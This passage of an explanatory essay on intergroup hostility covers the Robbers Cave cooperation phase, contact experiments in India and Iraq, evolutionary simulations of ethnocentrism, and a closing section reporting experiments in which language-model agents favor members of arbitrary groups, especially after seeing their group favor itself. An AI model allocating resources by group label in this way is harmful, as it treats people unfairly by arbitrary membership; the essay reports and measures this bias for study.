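The first meeting was the session where the boys guessed numbers of beans. A Rattler noticed that the pencils were the "Eagle" brand and dropped his, and most of the other Rattlers did too. Half an hour later the groups met again to rate each other. At supper they threw paper and leftovers. They sat apart during two short films that evening, and at breakfast some tried to kick each other. On July 4 they set off firecrackers by the roadside without mixing, and a Rattler accused an Eagle of hitting him on the head with a rock. At lunch that day the boys threw rolls and mashed potatoes at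 each other for about ten minutes. Some stopped for cake and ice cream, then started throwing food again.

Sherif and colleagues concluded that contact alone doesn't reduce hostility, but their contact sessions were a poor test of that claim. The bean session was part of a contest for five dollars, and the second meeting required the boys to decide how many of their rivals were sneaky. The contact phase also lasted only two days, right after the worst fighting, while the joint tasks that followed lasted more than four. Still, the boys remained hostile at the meals and the firecrackers, where there was nothing to win, so ending the tournament was evidently not enough to end the hostility quickly.

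### Thirst, a film and a truck

On the day of the food fight, the staff shut off the camp's water at a tank more than a mile away. They put two boulders over the valve and stuffed sacking into the tank's faucet. They also told the boys that vandals had tampered with the water system in the past, so that they wouldn't blame the adults, as the boys at Middle Grove had.

The boys volunteered to look for the fault in four search parties, each made up of only Rattlers or only Eagles. When they met at the tank they were thirsty, and the Eagles had no canteens. Boys from both groups took turns digging at the sacking with their knives while up to 19 of them crowded around. After more than 45 minutes, an adult finished the job with wrenches. The Rattlers let the Eagles drink first. At supper that evening, the two groups threw food at each other again.

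The next morning the cook told the boys that she couldn't keep making such good meals if she had to spend so much time cleaning up. The food fights stopped, probably more because of what she said than because of the water shortage.

That day the staff offered to rent *Treasure Island* for $15 but said the camp couldn't pay all of it. Myers, an Eagle, first suggested that the Eagles pay nothing. He later proposed $3.50 from each group, and Mills, the Rattlers' leader, had all the boys vote on it. Since there were fewer Eagles, each of them owed 39 cents and each Rattler only 31, but both groups thought the deal was fair. They still saw themselves as two groups and wanted to split the cost evenly between the groups rather than among the boys.

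The groups had no joint task the next day, but they agreed to take turns going into the mess hall first. On the fifth day of this stage, they traveled in separate trucks to Cedar Lake, 60 miles away. A staff member got into a truck to fetch lunch and pretended it wouldn't start. Mills ran for the tug-of-war rope. On the first pull, most of the Eagles held one end and most of the Rattlers the other. By the second pull, the boys were thoroughly mixed, and when the truck started, they cheered that they had won the tug-of-war against it.

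The leading Eagles had just decided against sharing the cooking with the Rattlers, but the meat came in a single eight-pound can, and boys from both groups began cutting and serving it while they were still arguing. When Myers mistook salt for sugar and poured it into the Kool-Aid, neither group scolded him. The staff had also mixed up the parts of the two tents, so the groups had to trade parts before they could pitch them. When the truck stalled again before supper, the boys pulled it without discussing what to do.

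On the sixth day the staff said that only one truck was fit for a trip to the Arkansas border. Simpson, a Rattler, wanted the Eagles to go back to camp, but Mills and an Eagle named Clark led everyone to the truck. On the way, the boys laughed about the raids and sang both groups' songs. That night each group performed skits for the other. The two groups went home on one bus, and the Rattlers used the five dollars they had won in the bean contest to buy malted milks for all 20 boys.

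### Why the first cooperation didn't last

Once the water was running, the boys had no reason to cooperate, but they still had their grudges and had promised each other at lunch to resume the food fight at supper. Sherif and colleagues think the effect of cooperating built up over several tasks because the boys were working out ways of dealing with each other. For example, they started taking turns to settle who entered the mess hall first, and later took turns with songs and skits.

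Boys who preferred to stay apart also lost influence. Mason, who had led the Eagles during the tournament, made friends with individual Rattlers but still wanted the Eagles to do things separately. The other Eagles followed him less and less. Sherif and colleagues wrote that successful cooperation made it harder for such boys to make their voices count. This seems plausible, but the boys were also getting to know one another, which could have had the same effect without any new rules.

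### How far the boys' opinions changed

At the end of camp, the staff repeated the friendship questions and the ratings they had used after the tournament.

| Measure | Rattlers before | Rattlers after | Eagles before | Eagles after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendship choices that went to the out-group | 6.4% | 36.4% | 7.5% | 23.2% (printed) |
| Choices of most disliked boys that went to the out-group | 75% | 15% | 95% | 47.1% |
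| Unfavorable ratings of the out-group | 53% | 4.5% | 76.9% | 22.6% |
| Favorable ratings of the out-group | 34.9% | 86.3% | 15.4% | 68% |
| Most favorable possible ratings of the in-group | 86.3% | 77.3% | 79.6% | 53.7% |

The book's final friendship figures for the Eagles are inconsistent. It lists 41 choices of Eagles and 15 of Rattlers, which would put Rattlers at 26.8% of the choices, but it gives 23.2%. That percentage would fit 43 choices of Eagles and 13 of Rattlers, so either the counts or the percentages are wrong. In either case, the Eagles chose more Rattlers as friends than before.

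If the boys had ignored groups and picked friends at random, about 47% of the Rattlers' choices would have gone to Eagles, since each Rattler could choose among ten other Rattlers and nine Eagles. About 58% of the Eagles' choices would have gone to Rattlers, since each Eagle could choose among eight other Eagles and eleven Rattlers. By this standard, the Rattlers had gone about three quarters of the way to ignoring the division, and the Eagles less than half.

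The Rattlers mostly added friends. Their choices of Eagles rose from 5 to 36, while their choices of one another fell only from 73 to 63. The Eagles' choices of one another fell by about 20, while their choices of Rattlers rose by only 8 or 10, so the percentage of their choices that went to Rattlers rose partly because they named fewer of their own group.

The boys' opinions changed a great deal in a week, but it isn't certain that the joint tasks were the reason. Tempers may have cooled after the tournament, and the boys were tired and about to go home. The adults, who had spent the previous stage arranging frustrations, now provided steaks, a film and a restaurant lunch, and these treats might well have made the boys feel kinder toward everybody.

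To separate these influences, Sherif would have needed one camp where hostile groups had the same outings but no joint problems, and another where they stayed apart for a week. Boys from the two groups were catching lizards together at the water tank only a few hours after the mashed potato fight, so rest or the passage of time probably doesn't explain their friendliness then. But that friendliness had faded by supper, and the lasting change came over days when other conditions were changing too.

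### When a joint effort fails

The staff at Robbers Cave made sure that all the joint tasks succeeded. The driver decided when the truck would start, and an adult with a wrench got the water running. Outside experiments, groups that work together on a real problem often fail, and then each can blame the other.

In 1977 Stephen Worchel, Virginia Andreoli and Robert Folger tested this in a laboratory. Pairs of groups first competed, cooperated or worked independently. They then worked together on tasks, and the experimenters controlled whether they succeeded or failed. Success made members of the two groups like each other more, whatever had happened before. Failure made groups that had competed like each other less, but it did not have this effect on groups that had cooperated. Trying to reconcile enemies by giving them a shared problem is therefore risky, because failing together is most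 likely to backfire for them.

Poor performance doesn't always spoil relations, though. *Has Intergroup Contact Delivered?* (Lowe, 2024) describes an experiment in which Arkadev Ghosh randomly assigned Hindu workers at a factory in West Bengal, India, to all-Hindu teams or to teams that included Muslims. Mixed teams were less productive at tasks that needed constant coordination, yet these were the only tasks on which working with Muslims tended to improve the Hindus' attitudes. This supports Sherif's view that people have to depend on each other for contact to reduce hostility. But the factory teams, unlike Sherif's groups, had not recently fought over a prize, and producing somewhat less is a milder disappointment than failing.

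### One group instead of two

Samuel Gaertner and John Dovidio proposed that cooperation reduces bias by changing how people see the groups. Members of two groups that work together may begin to see themselves as one group, and then extend to former outsiders the favoritism they already show their own group.

In a 1989 experiment, they and their colleagues brought together two groups of three people who had each worked on a problem separately. They used details such as the seating and the group names to make the six people feel like one group, two groups or separate individuals. People showed less bias in the one-group and separate-individuals conditions than in the two-group condition. In the one-group condition, this was because they liked the former out-group more, while in the separate-individuals condition it was because they liked their former in-group less.

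A second experiment, published the following year, varied cooperation separately. Members of groups that cooperated felt more like one group and were less biased, and statistical analysis suggested that feeling like one group helped explain the lower bias. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for cooperation's effects, because the experimenters could assign people to cooperate but couldn't directly assign them to feel like one group.

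The boys at Robbers Cave hardly needed to merge into one group to get along. On the last evening they still performed as Rattlers and Eagles, and after the trip to Arkansas they shouted goodbye to each other by group name. The laboratory participants were strangers whose groups had never raided each other, and merging may be easier for people who have belonged to their groups for only half an hour.

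### Cricket in India and football in Iraq

Two field experiments used real teams, with the random assignment that Sherif's joint tasks lacked. In the first, published by Lowe in 2021, 1,261 young Indian men of different castes either played in month-long cricket leagues or served as a control group. Lowe randomized whether a player's teammates came from his own caste group or from others, and which teams he faced. This allowed Lowe to compare the effects of having men of another caste as teammates and as opponents.

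Men whose teammates all came from other castes later picked about 50% more players from other castes for a future match. They also became friends and traded with men of other castes who hadn't been on their team, though these effects were weaker and didn't reach beyond the village. Playing against other castes had negative effects, but Lowe describes the estimates as imprecise. VoxDev's *Can contact between groups reduce prejudice?*, a summary of this research, states more firmly that playing against other castes reduced friendships and efficiency in trade. Either way, the difference between teammates and opponents fits realistic conflict theory, though playing as opponents led to nothing as hostile as the raids at Robbers Cave.

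Lowe also paid some players for their own performance, which gave teammates a reason to compete, and others for their team's performance. Mixed teams improved relations by about the same amount under both systems. Some rivalry among teammates seems to do little harm once players want their team to win.

In *Building social cohesion between Christians and Muslims through soccer in post-ISIS Iraq*, Mousa (2020) studied people with far better reasons for distrust. The armed group ISIS had driven about 100,000 Christians out of their homes, and many of them believed that Muslim neighbors had helped. Mousa recruited 42 Christian amateur football teams and randomly assigned each one to receive either three more Christian players or three Muslim players. The analysis covers 183 to 459 Christian players, depending on the outcome.

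| What Christian players did | Effect of having Muslim teammates |
|---|---|
| Trained with Muslims six months later | 49 percentage points more likely |
| Voted to give a Muslim from another team a sportsmanship prize | 26 points more likely |
| Agreed to join a mixed team next season | 13 points more likely |
| Went to a mixed social event | No detectable effect |
| Used a voucher at a restaurant in mostly Muslim Mosul | No detectable effect |

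The largest effect partly reflects players who kept training with the same teammates, although 15% of the mixed teams also recruited Muslims from elsewhere. The prize vote is better evidence that the effect spread beyond teammates, because players couldn't vote for their own teammates, but the prize still went to someone in the league. Mousa detected no change in how players treated Muslims they had never met.

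The outcomes differed in effort and risk as well as in whom they involved. Voting for a good sport takes a moment, while Mosul was a 40-minute drive away, and a Christian might reasonably be afraid to go there. So the restaurant result doesn't prove that players felt no warmer toward Muslim strangers. But their survey answers also suggest that they felt no warmer, since they were no more comfortable with Muslim neighbors and blamed Muslims no less for what Christians had suffered.

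Competition in the leagues didn't seem to make anyone more hostile. Matches between all-Christian and mixed teams had no more yellow and red cards than other matches, and neither the all-Christian teams nor the Muslim players became more prejudiced over the season. These were ordinary football matches, so they are a better guide to sport than Sherif's tournament.

### Reviews of contact experiments

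In 1954 Allport proposed that contact reduces prejudice when people meet as equals, share goals, cooperate and have the support of authorities. A 2006 review of 515 studies by Thomas Pettigrew and Linda Tropp seemed to confirm that contact reduces prejudice, by an average of about 0.43 standard deviations. Contact seemed to help even when Allport's conditions were absent, and to improve attitudes toward groups that people hadn't met.

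Most of those studies weren't experiments. Paluck, Green and Green (2019), in *The contact hypothesis re-evaluated*, included only the 27 that randomly assigned people to contact and measured the results after a delay. According to Lowe, their average effect was 0.39, almost as large. But the effects were weaker for ethnic and racial prejudice, and the less precise studies tended to report larger effects. This is a warning sign, because an imprecise study needs a big effect to reach statistical significance:

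$$\text{smallest significant effect} \approx 1.96 \times \text{standard error}$$

An effect must be about 0.39 to be statistically significant in an experiment with a standard error of 0.2, but only about 0.10 in one with a standard error of 0.05. If researchers tend not to publish nonsignificant results, the small studies that are published will exaggerate the benefit. The trend across the studies that Paluck and colleagues collected implied that a perfectly precise experiment would find an effect of roughly zero. The three experiments with a plan written in advance had an average effect of 0.016.

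Lowe's review covers 34 experiments, with 35,391 participants in 20 countries, whose researchers had publicly registered what they would measure. In the 22 experiments that isolated the effect of contact with another group, the average effect was about 0.04 standard deviations. If half of people would otherwise answer yes to a yes-or-no question, an effect of this size would change that share by about two percentage points.

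The average effect was 0.16 for outcomes that could include the people someone had met, and 0.03 for outcomes about the out-group as a whole. The first figure is uncertain, since it comes from only six experiments and has a confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.36. But the cricket and football leagues show the same pattern, so the difference is probably real.

These experiments compared groups that existed before the researchers arrived, such as religions, castes and nationalities. Such groups are far larger than those at Sherif's camp, where a Rattler who made friends with nine Eagles had met the entire out-group. An Iraqi Christian who made friends with three Muslims had met only a tiny part of the out-group. Even if Sherif was right about his camp, his method may not do much to reduce prejudice toward a group made up mostly of strangers.

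Long contact under good conditions hasn't solved this problem. Restricting the review to face-to-face experiments that met all four of Allport's conditions didn't noticeably raise the average effect. In Hungary, two large experiments used school seating plans to place pupils beside classmates of another ethnicity or gender for about 180 hours, with no detectable effect on the attitudes and choices measured. In Afghanistan, more than 300 hours of job training alongside migrants didn't improve local people's attitudes or behavior toward them.

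A 2024 experiment in India by Chakraborty, Ghosh, Lowe and Nellis compared meeting many members of another group to spending more time with one member. According to VoxDev, meeting many people corrected false beliefs about the group, while sustained contact with one person built social and economic ties. Neither fully changed how participants treated the wider group.

Time spent only with one's own group can sometimes increase favoritism toward it. Alexandra Scacco and Shana Warren assigned some Christian and Muslim men in Nigeria to 16 weeks of vocational training. When the men later played a game in which they gave money away, those from single-religion classes favored their own religion more than men who had no training did. They gave more to members of both religions, but the increase was larger for their own. Across six experiments, though, the average effect of single-group classes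 and teams was close to zero.

Talking about prejudice may work better than spending time together. David Broockman and Joshua Kalla sent canvassers to homes in Florida to discuss transgender people and ask residents to think about others' experiences. The conversations raised tolerance by 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations, and the effect lasted at least three months. Transgender and non-transgender canvassers had similar effects. In later experiments, the same researchers also found benefits, but they were about half as large.

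Nearly all these experiments measured attitudes, friendships and small choices. Few tested whether contact makes people less willing to attack, so the research is better evidence about favoritism and derogation than about open hostility.

### Moving the boundary outward

Two groups can also unite against a third, as the boys at Winsted briefly did for their softball game against outsiders. In *Superordinate Goals in the Reduction of Intergroup Conflict*, Sherif calls this method effective but says he didn't use it in 1954 because uniting some groups against others leads to larger conflicts in the long run.

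This worry is reasonable because uniting against a common enemy can create more opponents than it removes. The 11 Rattlers and 9 Eagles formed $11 \times 9 = 99$ pairs of boys on opposite sides. If they had united against another camp of 20, there would have been $20 \times 20 = 400$ such pairs, and each boy would have had 20 opponents instead of 9 or 11.

This objection is strong against a common enemy, which can't unite anyone without an opponent, but weaker against a superordinate goal. The boys at the water tank needed a drink and could get one without anyone losing. The story about vandals gave them a possible culprit, but they spent their time on the faucet rather than looking for anyone.

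Merging groups under a shared identity is a harder case because the larger group still has outsiders, and people who cooperate at home don't necessarily behave well abroad. Sherif cites a count of the wars that major powers fought between 1850 and 1941, with 20 for Britain, nine for Japan, eight for Germany and seven for the United States. He thought Britain's total had more to do with holding an empire than with how Britons treated each other. But Brewer's evidence that people can be attached to their own group without disliking others applies to large groups as well as small ones, so hostility toward the larger group's outsiders isn't inevitable without a contest or a threat.

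A larger identity may also fail to help the people it is supposed to include. In Iraq, Christians with Muslim teammates agreed about 0.43 standard deviations more with statements about national unity, mainly because they came to see the country's ethnic and religious divisions as arbitrary. But they didn't feel any more comfortable about having Muslim neighbors.

Results from youth camps in India were more encouraging. Ghosh, Lowe and colleagues randomly assigned 412 Hindu and Muslim boys to two-week mixed camps or to a control group. The camps improved relations by 0.15 standard deviations among Hindus and 0.10 among Muslims, and friendships across the two religions remained more common a year later. The researchers found some evidence that lectures on an inclusive national identity helped, but little that singing and dancing together did.

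At these camps, Hindus on teams that were half Muslim were less willing to play with a Muslim stranger afterward than Hindus on teams with fewer Muslims, so more contact wasn't always better. The lectures may have worked partly because they were about Hindus and Muslims in general, including people the boys would never meet. But the boys were learning to think of themselves as Indians, so a full test would also have to measure how they felt afterward about people from other countries.

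## Computer simulations in which group bias evolves

Even young children have some experience of groups, so experiments on people can't show how little an individual must know or feel to favor its own group. In a computer simulation, the programmer decides exactly what the agents know. In several simulations, agents with no feelings and no memory come to help only others with the same arbitrary tag. The behavior spreads without any reasoning on their part, because agents that happen to behave this way leave more copies of themselves.

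### Four colors on a grid

The best-known model of this kind is by Hammond and Axelrod (2006). Its world is a grid of 50 by 50 squares whose edges wrap around, so every square has four neighbors. Each agent has one of four tags, which can be thought of as colors, and two rules. One rule determines whether it helps neighbors of its own color, and the other determines whether it helps neighbors of other colors.

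The grid starts empty, and the program repeats four steps 2,000 times:

1. A new agent with a random color and random rules appears on a random empty square.
2. The program sets every agent's chance of reproducing to 0.12. Each agent then follows its rules with each neighbor. Helping lowers the helper's chance by 0.01 and raises the neighbor's by 0.03.
3. Agents reproduce in random order, each with the chance it now has. A child copies its parent's color and rules, each of which mutates with a probability of 0.005, and takes an empty square next to the parent. If there is no empty square, there is no child.
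4. Each agent dies with a probability of 0.10.

Every meeting is a prisoner's dilemma, because an agent always saves 0.01 by not helping. The agents can't return favors to particular neighbors, since they remember nothing. The two rules allow four kinds of behavior, and mutation and immigration keep all four in the population. These are their average shares over the last 100 rounds:

| Whom the agent helps | Share of agents |
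|---|---|
| Own color only | 75% |
| Everyone | 15% |
| Nobody | 8% |
| Other colors only | 2% |

To see why helping only one's own color does so well, take two neighbors on the border between a red cluster and a blue one. The red agent helps only reds, and the blue agent helps everyone. Each has three neighbors of its own color, who help it. The red agent also gets help from the blue agent, so four neighbors help it and it helps three:

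$$4 \times 0.03 - 3 \times 0.01 = 0.09$$

The blue agent helps all four of its neighbors but gets help from only three:

$$3 \times 0.03 - 4 \times 0.01 = 0.05$$

The red agent's chance of reproducing is therefore 0.21 and the blue agent's is 0.17. When a square on the border becomes empty, a red child is more likely to fill it.

The red agent withholds help from its blue neighbor, but the program gives it no way to attack, destroy anything, or drive the blue agent off its square. The model therefore shows how in-group favoritism can spread, but it doesn't test out-group hostility. In *The Dangers Of Ethnocentrism*, Bravo (2014) extended the model with agents that can harm others, to study when xenophobia might emerge alongside favoritism or in its place.

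Favoring one's own color is an advantage only once clusters of different colors touch, which becomes common at about round 300, as the grid fills up. Before then, agents that help everyone do about as well as own-color helpers. In one set of 50 runs, agents that help everyone had a clear early lead in 16, own-color helpers had a clear early lead in another 16, and the other 18 were close. Own-color helpers finished ahead in all 50. In runs without own-color helpers, agents that help everyone easily outnumber the selfish ones. So in this model, generous agents can hold off freeloaders without discriminating. Discrimination spreads mainly because agents that practice it can exploit generous neighbors.

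### Children next door

A selfish agent with four helpful neighbors gains 0.12, more than either agent in the example. But its children settle beside it and are selfish too, so it is soon surrounded by relatives who give it nothing. Helpers do well because their children also settle beside them, and an agent surrounded by four helpful relatives gains $4 \times (0.03 - 0.01) = 0.08$ every round.

Biologists call this kin selection. In its simplest form, a rule named after the biologist W. D. Hamilton holds that helping spreads when

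$$rb > c$$

where $b$ is the benefit to the recipient, $c$ the cost to the helper, and $r$ how closely the two are related. With a benefit of 0.03 and a cost of 0.01, $r$ has to be above one third. On the grid, about 75% of meetings are between relatives, meaning agents descended from the same immigrant. Among neighbors of the same color, the figure is 89%. Axelrod, Hammond and Grafen (2004), in *Altruism via Kin-Selection Strategies That Rely on Arbitrary Tags*, had already presented the idea in terms of kinship. The colors are arbitrary at the start, but because children inherit them and stay close to home, they come to work rather like surnames.

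Kaznatcheev and Shultz (2011), in *Ethnocentrism Maintains Cooperation, but Keeping One's Children Close Fuels It*, tested this by placing children on random squares. Cooperation failed to emerge, with or without tags. When children stayed near their parents but had no tags, cooperation emerged but later declined if the benefit of help was low. The rate of cooperation was more than 40 percentage points higher with tags than without when the benefit was twice the cost, but less than 10 points higher when the benefit was four times the cost. Kaznatcheev and Shultz conclude that tags help maintain cooperation but don't create it.

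*The Geography of Ethnocentrism* goes further and reports that more cooperation evolves when groups are dropped from the model. The size of the benefit from help may explain part of the disagreement. At Hammond and Axelrod's settings, about 80% of agents on a grid without tags are helpers. With tags, about a fifth of meetings are between agents of different colors, so the shares in the table above imply that agents help in roughly $0.75 \times 0.8 + 0.15 = 75\%$ of meetings. Tags therefore seem to add little or nothing to cooperation at these settings, though they may add more where help is less valuable. The model is weak support for the idea that cooperation requires favoritism.

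### Which changes the grid model survives

Hammond and Axelrod's result holds across a range of parameter values, but it depends on where agents live and how they inherit their color.

| Change to the model | Result |
|---|---|
| Double or halve the grid size, number of rounds, number of tags or cost of helping | Own-color helpers still dominate |
| Give each agent 16 neighbors instead of 4 | Own-color helpers only tie with agents that help nobody |
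| Pair agents at random, four meetings a round | 86% help nobody and 10% help only their own color |
| Let a child's color mutate 30% of the time | Agents that help everyone overtake own-color helpers |
| Let some agents recognize actual relatives | Those who help only relatives reach 76%, and own-color helpers fall to 16% |

Agents stop benefiting from discriminating by color if color becomes a bad guide to family, and they do better by using a more reliable guide if they have one. Kaznatcheev and Shultz also cite earlier work in which the bias didn't persist when the ability to tell colors apart carried a larger fitness penalty.

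Even the 10% in the random pairings depends on the number of colors. With four colors, an agent that helps only its own color helps fewer agents than one that helps only the other three, so it loses less. With two colors this advantage disappears, and both kinds of agent end up at about 5%.

### Generosity and war

Choi and Bowles (2007), in *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, simulated early human foragers and found that loyalty to one's own group and hatred of outsiders can evolve together, much as Sumner supposed. The simulation has 20 groups of 26 adults, and each adult has two hypothetical genes. One determines whether a person is altruistic, and the other whether they are tolerant or parochial, meaning hostile to other groups.

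An altruist gives up 0.01 to produce a benefit of 0.02, which all 26 members share, so the altruist gets back less than 0.001. Tolerant people gain from peaceful dealings with tolerant members of other groups, and parochial people miss out on these gains. Only parochial altruists fight. Other parochial people are hostile too, but they won't risk their lives for the group.

Each generation, every group meets another. If $t_1$ and $t_2$ are the shares of tolerant people in the two groups, and $f_1$ and $f_2$ the shares of fighters, then

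$$P(\text{hostile meeting}) = 1 - t_1 t_2, \qquad P(\text{war, if hostile}) = |f_1 - f_2|$$

Suppose one group is 30% tolerant with 60% fighters, and the other is 50% tolerant with 40% fighters. A meeting between them has an 85% chance of being hostile, and a hostile meeting has a 20% chance of leading to war, so the overall chance of war is 17%. In a war, 14% of the fighters on both sides die. If the stronger group wins, half of the survivors on the losing side also die, and children of the winners fill the empty places. Evenly matched groups do not fight.

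Neither trait would last without the other, since altruists pay for benefits that mostly go to other people and parochials lose the gains from trade. Even a fighter would have more children on average by giving up fighting, despite the greater risk that the group would be defeated. But groups with many fighters tend to beat groups with few, and then fill the losers' land with their own children. Over long periods, the simulated population spends most of its time near one of two states:

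| | Peaceful state | Warlike state |
|---|---|---|
| Altruists | about 15% | about 85% |
| Parochials | about 15% | about 85% |
| People who are both | 4% | about 67% |
| Meetings that are hostile | 24% | about 75% |

Moves from one state to the other are rare but can take fewer than 200 generations, or about 5,000 years. In the warlike state, 3.6% of the population dies in war each generation. Choi and Bowles compare this with an estimate for early humans, based on archaeology and studies of foragers, that is more than three times as high, so the model works without an implausible amount of killing.

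Changing how much altruists lose and others gain, within plausible limits, makes little difference. Larger groups and more migration reduce both the number of fighters and the deaths in war, because they make the groups more alike. Heavier losses among defeated civilians increase both.

This is much closer to open hostility than anything on Hammond and Axelrod's grid, but Choi and Bowles put the hostility into the model as a gene and gave groups the means to kill. Everyone in their model is either tolerant or hostile, so nobody can favor their own group and simply ignore outsiders. Because the model leaves out such people, it can't show that loyalty needs aggression, only that the two can support each other when groups fight over land. Choi and Bowles also point out that nobody has found such genes, and that teaching can redirect or override people's hostility to outsiders.

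### Prejudice that spreads by copying

*Indirect Reciprocity and the Evolution of Prejudicial Groups* (Whitaker, Colombo and Rand, 2018) describes a model in which bias affects how agents judge one another. One hundred agents belong to five fixed populations. Five thousand times per generation, a randomly chosen agent can help another by giving up an amount equal to 70% of the recipient's benefit. An agent's reputation, which ranges from −5 to +5, rises when it helps and falls when it refuses to help an agent whose reputation is at least as good as its own.

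Each agent also has a level of prejudice $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Agents from the same population with the same $\alpha$ count as one group, and an agent discounts the reputation of everyone else:

$$\text{perceived reputation} = (1 - \alpha) \times \text{actual reputation}$$

Suppose an agent with a reputation of 3 and a prejudice of 0.5 meets an outsider with a reputation of 4. It treats the 4 as a 2. The rule that comes to dominate is to help anyone whose reputation is at least equal to one's own, so the agent refuses. Its own group thinks the refusal was justified and doesn't mark it down, but its reputation in the wider population suffers. In the terms used for people, this is closest to out-group derogation, and the only damage it does is that outsiders miss out on help. (The formula has an odd side effect, because a prejudiced agent should see an outsider's reputation of −4 as −2,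 which is an improvement.)

After each generation, some agents copy another agent's strategy, and agents that have earned more are more likely to be copied. Whitaker and colleagues started with unprejudiced agents and let random changes introduce prejudice. High levels of it emerged within 10,000 generations. Prejudiced agents kept what they would have given to outsiders, without losing their good reputation in their own group. Unprejudiced agents continued to give to outsiders who gave nothing back. Cooperation also grew, but mostly within groups.

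The outcome was different when Whitaker and colleagues fixed how often agents met outsiders and copied them. Three quite different arrangements produced about the same level of cooperation, roughly 0.7:

| Meetings within the group | Copying within the group | Average prejudice |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 50% | 0–0.1 |
| 20–70% | 30% | 0.3–0.4 |
| 80–90% | 90% | 0.6–0.7 |

A high level of cooperation is possible with hardly any prejudice. Prejudice was also lower when helping required less sacrifice. It was higher when the agents were split 90 to 10 instead of evenly, because an advantageous prejudice spreads quickly in a small population and agents in the larger one can then copy it. Once every agent was fully prejudiced, prejudice declined only when about 90% of meetings were with outsiders, and it declined further when there were more populations.

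When most of their meetings are with outsiders, prejudiced simulated agents receive less help, so fewer others copy them. This process differs from making friends on a cricket team because the agents don't come to like the outsiders they meet. The result therefore shouldn't be read as support for contact programs.

Whitaker and colleagues suggest that similar groups could form among autonomous machines that rely on each other's resources, since prejudice in their model requires very little intelligence. This is possible, but would depend on how the machines learn and what their designers reward.

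### From simulated agents to people

Similar biases arise from kinship in the grid model, from conquest in the war model and from reputation in the model by Whitaker and colleagues. In *Groupwise information sharing promotes ingroup favoritism in indirect reciprocity* (Nakamura and Masuda, 2012), favoritism arises when agents share information about reputations within their own group. In *Group reciprocity and the evolution of stereotyping* (2022), agents judge others by their group and often underestimate how likely outsiders are to cooperate. Sudden economic crises make this worse, but the stereotypes can become positive under better conditions.

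With so many ways to produce bias, the fact that people are biased is little help in choosing between them. Bayes' rule makes this precise. For two models $A$ and $B$,

$$\frac{P(A \mid \text{bias})}{P(B \mid \text{bias})} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \times \frac{P(\text{bias} \mid A)}{P(\text{bias} \mid B)}$$

If both models nearly always produce bias, the last fraction is close to 1, so seeing bias in people barely changes the odds between the models. A useful test has to measure something on which the models' predictions differ.

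One such test is whether favoritism depends on the partner knowing which group a person belongs to. Hammond and Axelrod's agents react only to their neighbor's color, so they would behave the same way if the neighbor couldn't see theirs. People show less favoritism when their partner doesn't know their group, which fits the reputation-based models better.

Minimal groups are another difficulty for the kinship explanation. On the grid, helping one's own color is advantageous because color is a good guide to family, whereas a label assigned by coin toss gives no information about kinship. A defender could reply that people evolved to favor those who share a visible mark and now apply the habit where it no longer makes sense. That may be true, but the simulation doesn't test it, because its colors remain informative unless somebody changes the mutation rate, and then the bias loses its advantage.

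The population on the grid also changes too slowly to explain Robbers Cave, where the Rattlers and the Eagles went from raiding cabins to sharing a bus home in about a week. An agent keeps the same rules all its life, so the population changes only through births and deaths. *Intragenerational Cultural Evolution and Ethnocentrism* (Hales and Edmonds, 2018) proposes modeling cultural change within a single generation instead.

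## Language-model agents sorted into arbitrary groups

A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text how to continue a piece of writing. Researchers can make it act as an agent by describing a situation to it and treating its answer as a decision. With most models, copies told that some are in group Blue and others in group Gold favor their own group. They do this without an inherited rule like the one that makes Hammond and Axelrod's simulated agents help their own color.

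In October 2026, Chen published the most detailed experiments on why language-model agents favor their own arbitrary group. The agents favored their group mainly after they had seen its members favor one another. When they could keep the points for themselves, the group label alone had a much smaller effect.

### Ten rounds of sharing

Each of Chen's societies has eight agents in two groups, which have names such as Blue and Gold or Circle and Square. Chen reshuffles the group names for every society so that none can acquire a meaning. The agents know each other only by handles such as A3. In each of ten rounds, every agent divides ten points between two others, one from each group. Each agent has a log of what it gave and received and which group everyone is in. The log grows to about thirty entries.

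Each agent then makes a series of separate decisions about how to divide ten points, with no memory of its previous decision. Sometimes it sees its log and sometimes not, and sometimes it sees which group each candidate belongs to and sometimes not. Let $F$ be the points that it gives the in-group candidate minus the points that it gives the out-group candidate. Chen measures two differences:

$$\text{label effect} = F(\text{label, no log}) - F(\text{no label, no log})$$

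$$\text{history effect} = F(\text{label, log}) - F(\text{label, no log})$$

The label effect is the favoritism that a group name produces in an agent with no earlier interactions. The history effect is the additional favoritism produced by ten rounds of sharing.

There are two versions of the task. In the costless version, the agent has to give away all ten points, and the prompt tells it that it gets nothing either way. In the costly version, it can keep as many as it likes. Chen tested fifteen OpenAI models and three of Anthropic's Claude models. These are the results for eight of them, in points out of ten:

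| Model | Label effect, costless | Label effect, costly | History effect, costless | History effect, costly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.23 | 1.84 | 0.42 | 3.77 |
| GPT-4o | 3.80 | 1.81 | 1.78 | 2.45 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.24 | 4.36 | 0.76 | 5.57 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.57 | 2.25 | 0.43 | 7.75 |
| o3 | 4.46 | 1.27 | 5.29 | 7.21 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.62 | 2.73 | 1.91 | 4.45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
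| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.00 | −0.08 | 0.00 | 0.07 |

In the costless version, the label effect was more than 3 points for twelve of the fifteen OpenAI models. Their median was about 6 points, which corresponds to an 8–2 split, and it fell to about 2 in the costly version. History added about 3.5 to 8 points for eleven of the fifteen models in the costly version, but usually only about 1 point in the costless version, partly because the label had left so little room for more favoritism. GPT-5.6 Terra, for example, favored its group by more than 9 points before it had seen any history.

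History also affected how agents treated strangers. Chen introduced two newcomers, one from each group, who had never dealt with anyone. In the costly version, a log of ten rounds increased GPT-4.1 mini's favoritism toward the newcomer from its own group by about 3.5 points. More rounds generally produced more favoritism, although GPT-5.6 Terra reached its maximum after two.

### Points and shares

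These figures partly depend on how many points the agents give away. If an agent keeps $k$ points and gives a share $s$ of the rest to the in-group candidate, then

$$F = (10 - k)(2s - 1)$$

Agents in the costly version kept between 3.4 and 8.7 points without a log, depending on the model. With a log, agents on all but two models kept at most 2.8 points.

Suppose an agent always gives its own group 80% of the points it gives away. If it gives away all ten points, $F$ is 6. If it keeps seven, $F$ falls to 1.8. If it then sees a log full of generous agents and goes back to keeping nothing, $F$ returns to 6. Chen's measure would show a history effect of 4.2 points, even though the agent's bias toward its own group never changed.

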